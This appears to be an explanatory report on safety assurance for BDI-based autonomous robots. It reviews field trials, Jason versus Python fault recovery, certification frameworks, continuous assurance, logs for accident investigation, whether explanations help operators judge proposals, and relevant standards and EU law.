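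Karim and Heinze described work with JACK on uncrewed aircraft in *Experiences with the Design and Implementation of an Agent-based Autonomous UAV Controller* (2005). More recently, Frering and Steinbauer-Wagner's *An Adaptable Multi-Robot Support System for Disaster Response* describes a Jason-based system that they tested with firefighters in mountainous terrain. A drone looked for hotspots with a thermal camera, and a ground vehicle then brought a water tank. The firefighters rated the system positively, but the trial exposed limits in its autonomy and reliability. Two more field tests followed.

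Their paper prints a simplified version of one agent program, which contains errors. The agent believes that `r1` is an available drone, but it responds to a new search area by sending `d1`. Every plan for covering an area requires the agent to believe that the chosen robot is a drone, so no plan applies and the goal fails. The printed plan for cancelling a search also marks the drone as free without sending it a cancel command. These faults may exist only in the simplified version, but they are a good reason for an assessor to ask for the exact files that ran in a trial.

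Parmoun and Esfandiari, in *An Extended BDI Case Study Toward Campus Mail Delivery*, say that robotic applications of BDI are often limited in scope and mostly confined to simulation. They tested wall following, intersections, docking and collision handling on their robot Hermes, with 30 runs per scenario in simulation and 5 on the robot. They report high success rates in both, but even five successes in five robot runs would leave a 95% upper confidence bound of 45% on the failure rate.

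Hermes also handles collisions only after its bumper touches something, by backing up and turning. For tunnels it shares with pedestrians, a safety case would need either evidence that such contact is harmless or a plan that prevents it.

Hermes receives new percepts every 0.1 seconds, and its average reasoning cycle takes much less than that. The rare slow cycles occur when no plan applies to the current beliefs, so the agent is slowest in situations nobody planned for. Parmoun and Esfandiari point out that a queue of up to ten messages prevents data loss during a slow cycle. However, ten messages cover a full second, so the agent may then work through old percepts while the robot is moving. On a smaller two-wheeled robot, *Embedding Autonomous Agents in Resource-Constrained Robotic Platforms* (2026) found that carrying out actions took up most of each cycle and that decisions needed little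 computation.

None of these systems seems to have a public record of operating hours and dangerous failures. The trials show that BDI agents can run on real hardware, but they can't support a claim about rare accidents.

### Jason compared with Python

If BDI programs recover from faults better than ordinary programs, that is some reason to prefer them even without a long field record. Du and Cardoso tested this in the third experiment of their comparison between Jason and Python. They added simulated robots and made a navigation agent fail. The system detected the failure, interrupted the affected tasks and gave the goals to the remaining robots.

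As Parmoun and Esfandiari summarise the results, Python ran marginally faster but was much slower at handling failures. Du and Cardoso also judged BDI better for switching tasks and for maintenance.

Jason's faster response to a failed robot is encouraging, because a late response can be a hazard in itself. But the size of the advantage depends on the quality of the Python program's failure handling. An agent that stops working is also easier to detect than one that keeps reporting plausible but false positions. A fast recovery can still be unsafe, for example if the replacement robot takes a route through a radiation field.

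### Certifying reactions, rules and principles

Regulators are used to certifying machines and licensing people separately, and an autonomous robot does some of the work of both. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2021), Michael Fisher, Viviana Mascardi and colleagues propose three layers:

| Layer | What it covers | Inspection robot |
|---|---|---|
| reactions | fast, low-level control | braking and steering |
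| rules | explicit rules for known situations | keep a set distance from drums |
| principles | what to do when rules conflict or none applies | protect people before equipment |

Engineers can assess the reactions with established testing and control analysis. The rules suit a BDI agent well because a model checker can check the agent's decisions against them.

The principles are harder to judge because they can conflict. Suppose radiation is rising and the only way out passes too close to a drum. The robot must break either the rule about distance or the rule about avoiding radiation. A programmer can rank the two rules, and a tool can prove that the agent follows the ranking, but someone with the authority to accept the risk has to decide whether the ranking is acceptable. The framework is a roadmap for research and regulation, so a robot cannot yet obtain a certificate under it.

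### Keeping the case up to date

An assurance case can become wrong after a software update, a worn part or a change in the store. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite earlier findings that people maintain safety cases largely by hand, which is expensive and prone to error. Their continuous assurance framework, which they also presented at a workshop in May 2026, has three phases:

- At design time, engineers verify models of the robot and link each result to a claim in the assurance case.
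- During operation, monitors watch the assumptions behind the claims. A broken assumption, or a confidence score below a threshold such as 0.95, reopens the claim.
- After a change, engineers work out which claims it affects and redo that evidence, taking into account its cost and its importance for safety.

Only the design-time phase has been built so far. The example is a Scout Mini robot that patrols four waypoints in a nuclear store, modelled as state machines and not as a BDI agent. A safety wrapper slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and stops it at a higher one. The model checker FDR4 explored 209 states and confirmed that the wrapper never deadlocks and is deterministic.

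A plugin then runs PRISM whenever an engineer saves a changed list of requirements, and rebuilds the matching part of the argument. The argument uses Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to the reasoning and evidence for it. This removes copying errors, but it doesn't check that a formula matches its description. One requirement has the description that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode. Its formula is:

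P≥1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)]

This formula means that every mission, with probability 1, reaches a moment when radiation is at warning level and the robot is in Caution mode. A patrol through a store where radiation stays below warning level would violate it, although nothing went wrong. A wrapper that failed to respond to the first warning but responded to the second would satisfy it. With G for "always", P≥1 [G (rad = 1 → F sw ≥ 1)] is closer to the description. Automatically regenerating the argument would keep it up to date but would not correct the wrong claim.

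Stopping is also a poor response to high radiation. The stopped robot ignores its operator and waits for someone to retrieve it, which would expose that person to the radiation. Elsewhere the paper describes the same mode as triggering "immediate withdrawal", which would be a different behaviour.

Safety assessment of automated road vehicles in use is also at an early stage. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as still conceptual and not yet operational.

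### Logs for investigators

When a robot hits a drum, an investigator needs to know which part of the case was wrong. Luckcuck and colleagues propose sending all of the robot's information through a central component that stores sensor data, the resulting beliefs, and which plan the agent triggered and why. Parts of the robot can still communicate directly if they send a copy. With such a record, the investigator can follow the chain and find where it broke:

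| What the record contains | Where to look |
|---|---|
| no obstacle in the raw scan | the scanner |
| an obstacle in the raw scan, but no percept | the threshold code or the message link |
| a belief in the obstacle, but no plan adopted | the context conditions |
| a plan adopted, but no stop command | the choice of which intention to advance |
| a stop command, but the wheels kept turning | the motors or the software that controls them |

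An investigator could not tell the first two cases apart from a log of beliefs alone. The record also needs accurate timestamps and the version number of every program, or the investigator may study plans that the robot was not running.

Inspectors could use the same component before an accident to ask, for example, why the robot can't go to Waypoint X. Luckcuck and colleagues note that such dry runs probably require changes to the agent's reasoning cycle. A dry run is a convenient test, but a refusal shows only how the agent acts on its current beliefs. If someone updates the map to show no drum near X, the agent may agree to go, so the inspector still needs a model checker to cover the other cases.

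### Whether explanations help people rely on the agent

An operator often has to decide immediately whether to accept what the robot proposes. Explanations help only if they make people more likely to accept good proposals and reject bad ones, and there is little evidence that explanations from BDI agents do this.

Luckcuck and colleagues draw on an interview study in which 16 people with a stake in nuclear robotics considered scenarios and said what they would want to know. Their answers are useful for designing explanations, but the study did not measure decisions. In another study, summarised in EMAS's *Programme*, Radeva and Cardoso had people play a cooking game with either a BDI partner or one trained by deep reinforcement learning. Participants found the BDI partner more predictable and its intentions easier to interpret, and they collaborated better with it. But people who can predict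 a partner's next move may still not notice when it is a mistake.

Research on other kinds of AI gives reason for caution. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Invented figures show why that matters. Suppose a robot makes 100 proposals, of which 80 are right:

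| | Right proposals accepted | Wrong proposals accepted | Correct judgements by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| without explanations | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 |
| with explanations | 78 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 80 |

The operator accepts 96 proposals instead of 80 but is no better overall at judging them. If wrong proposals can lead to collisions, the explanations have made the robot more dangerous, even though a questionnaire about trust would probably show an improvement.

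A BDI agent's explanation can describe its reasoning accurately even when its beliefs are false. For example, the agent may report "My sensors tell me there is an obstacle" when the obstacle is a reflection. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest adding an image of the perceived obstacle for the operator to check, which seems much better than a sentence alone because it gives the operator a way to find the error. They also recommend giving less detail in an emergency, when reading an explanation could use up the time needed to act.

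A good experiment would give the agent false beliefs and faulty plans, and compare how often operators catch them with and without explanations. Until someone runs one, an assurance case should not count explanations as protection against the agent's mistakes.

### Standards and law

The main documents do different jobs. The first three below are standards, which bind a developer only when a law, regulator or contract calls for them:

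| Document | Edition or date | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | second edition, 2010 | safety functions in electronic and programmable systems, with target failure rates |
| ISO 21448 | first edition, 2022 | hazards in road vehicles that arise without any fault |
| UL 4600 | third edition, 2023 | what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover |
| Safety Assessment Principles of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation | 2014, revised 2020 | guidance for inspectors who judge nuclear safety cases |
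| EU Machinery Regulation | applies from 20 January 2027 | legal safety requirements for machines sold in the EU |
| EU AI Act | high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | legal duties for high-risk AI systems |

A third edition of IEC 61508 has been in preparation, so a developer should confirm which edition a contract refers to. The standard sets four safety integrity levels. Even the lowest requires a safety function that has to act more than once a year to average fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. The Scout Mini agent intervened several times in one simulated mission, so its stop function would count as one of these functions.

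Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence from operation alone takes about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure. One robot would need 34 years, and a fleet of 100 would need about four months. Developers therefore have to rely heavily on evidence about the design, which can include a proof about the agent's decisions. From the second level up, the standard also advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults. That could be an obstacle for an agent that switches a satellite's fuel lines, though probably not for one that only stops a robot.

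ISO 21448 fits the problem of false beliefs better, because a scanner that misses a dark drum may be working as designed. Fraunhofer IKS's *Closing the Gaps* relates such risks to complexity and uncertainty, and proposes criteria for deployment decisions. ISO 21448 covers road vehicles, so a team building a warehouse robot can use its method but cannot claim that the standard applies. UL 4600 covers autonomous products more broadly. It helps developers find gaps in a safety case but does not set a failure rate that every product must meet.

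In the UK nuclear industry, a site's operator needs an adequate safety case, and the regulator does not certify robots for general use. For software that matters to safety, inspectors look for evidence of a sound development process and for independent checks of the finished product. A proof by the agent's own developers is mainly the first kind of evidence. The British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators have also published joint principles on AI. Abeywickrama and colleagues summarise these as covering safety and security engineering, human factors, AI architecture, management over the system's life, and documentation. They argue that their framework aligns with the principles, but this is their own assessment, not a regulator's approval.

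The EU Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess certain safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A BDI agent with a fixed, handwritten plan library does not appear to fall into that group, but a learned obstacle detector might. The Regulation also requires records of safety-related decisions for autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour. An agent that adds new plans to its library during operation could raise the question of whether its behaviour is self-evolving, even if it uses no neural network.

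The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep technical documentation, log events automatically and allow effective human oversight. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties. According to *The National Law Review* (July 2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as safety components in some critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Machinery has its own Regulation, so a manufacturer should check how the amended Act treats it.

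Some BDI agents may not count as AI under the Act. Its recitals exclude software that only executes human-written rules, but include systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge. The Scout Mini's single stop plan looks like excluded software, while an agent that reasons from many beliefs to choose among hundreds of plans looks more like a system that draws inferences. If a learned classifier supplies the beliefs, the robot almost certainly contains an AI system, whether or not its plans count as AI.
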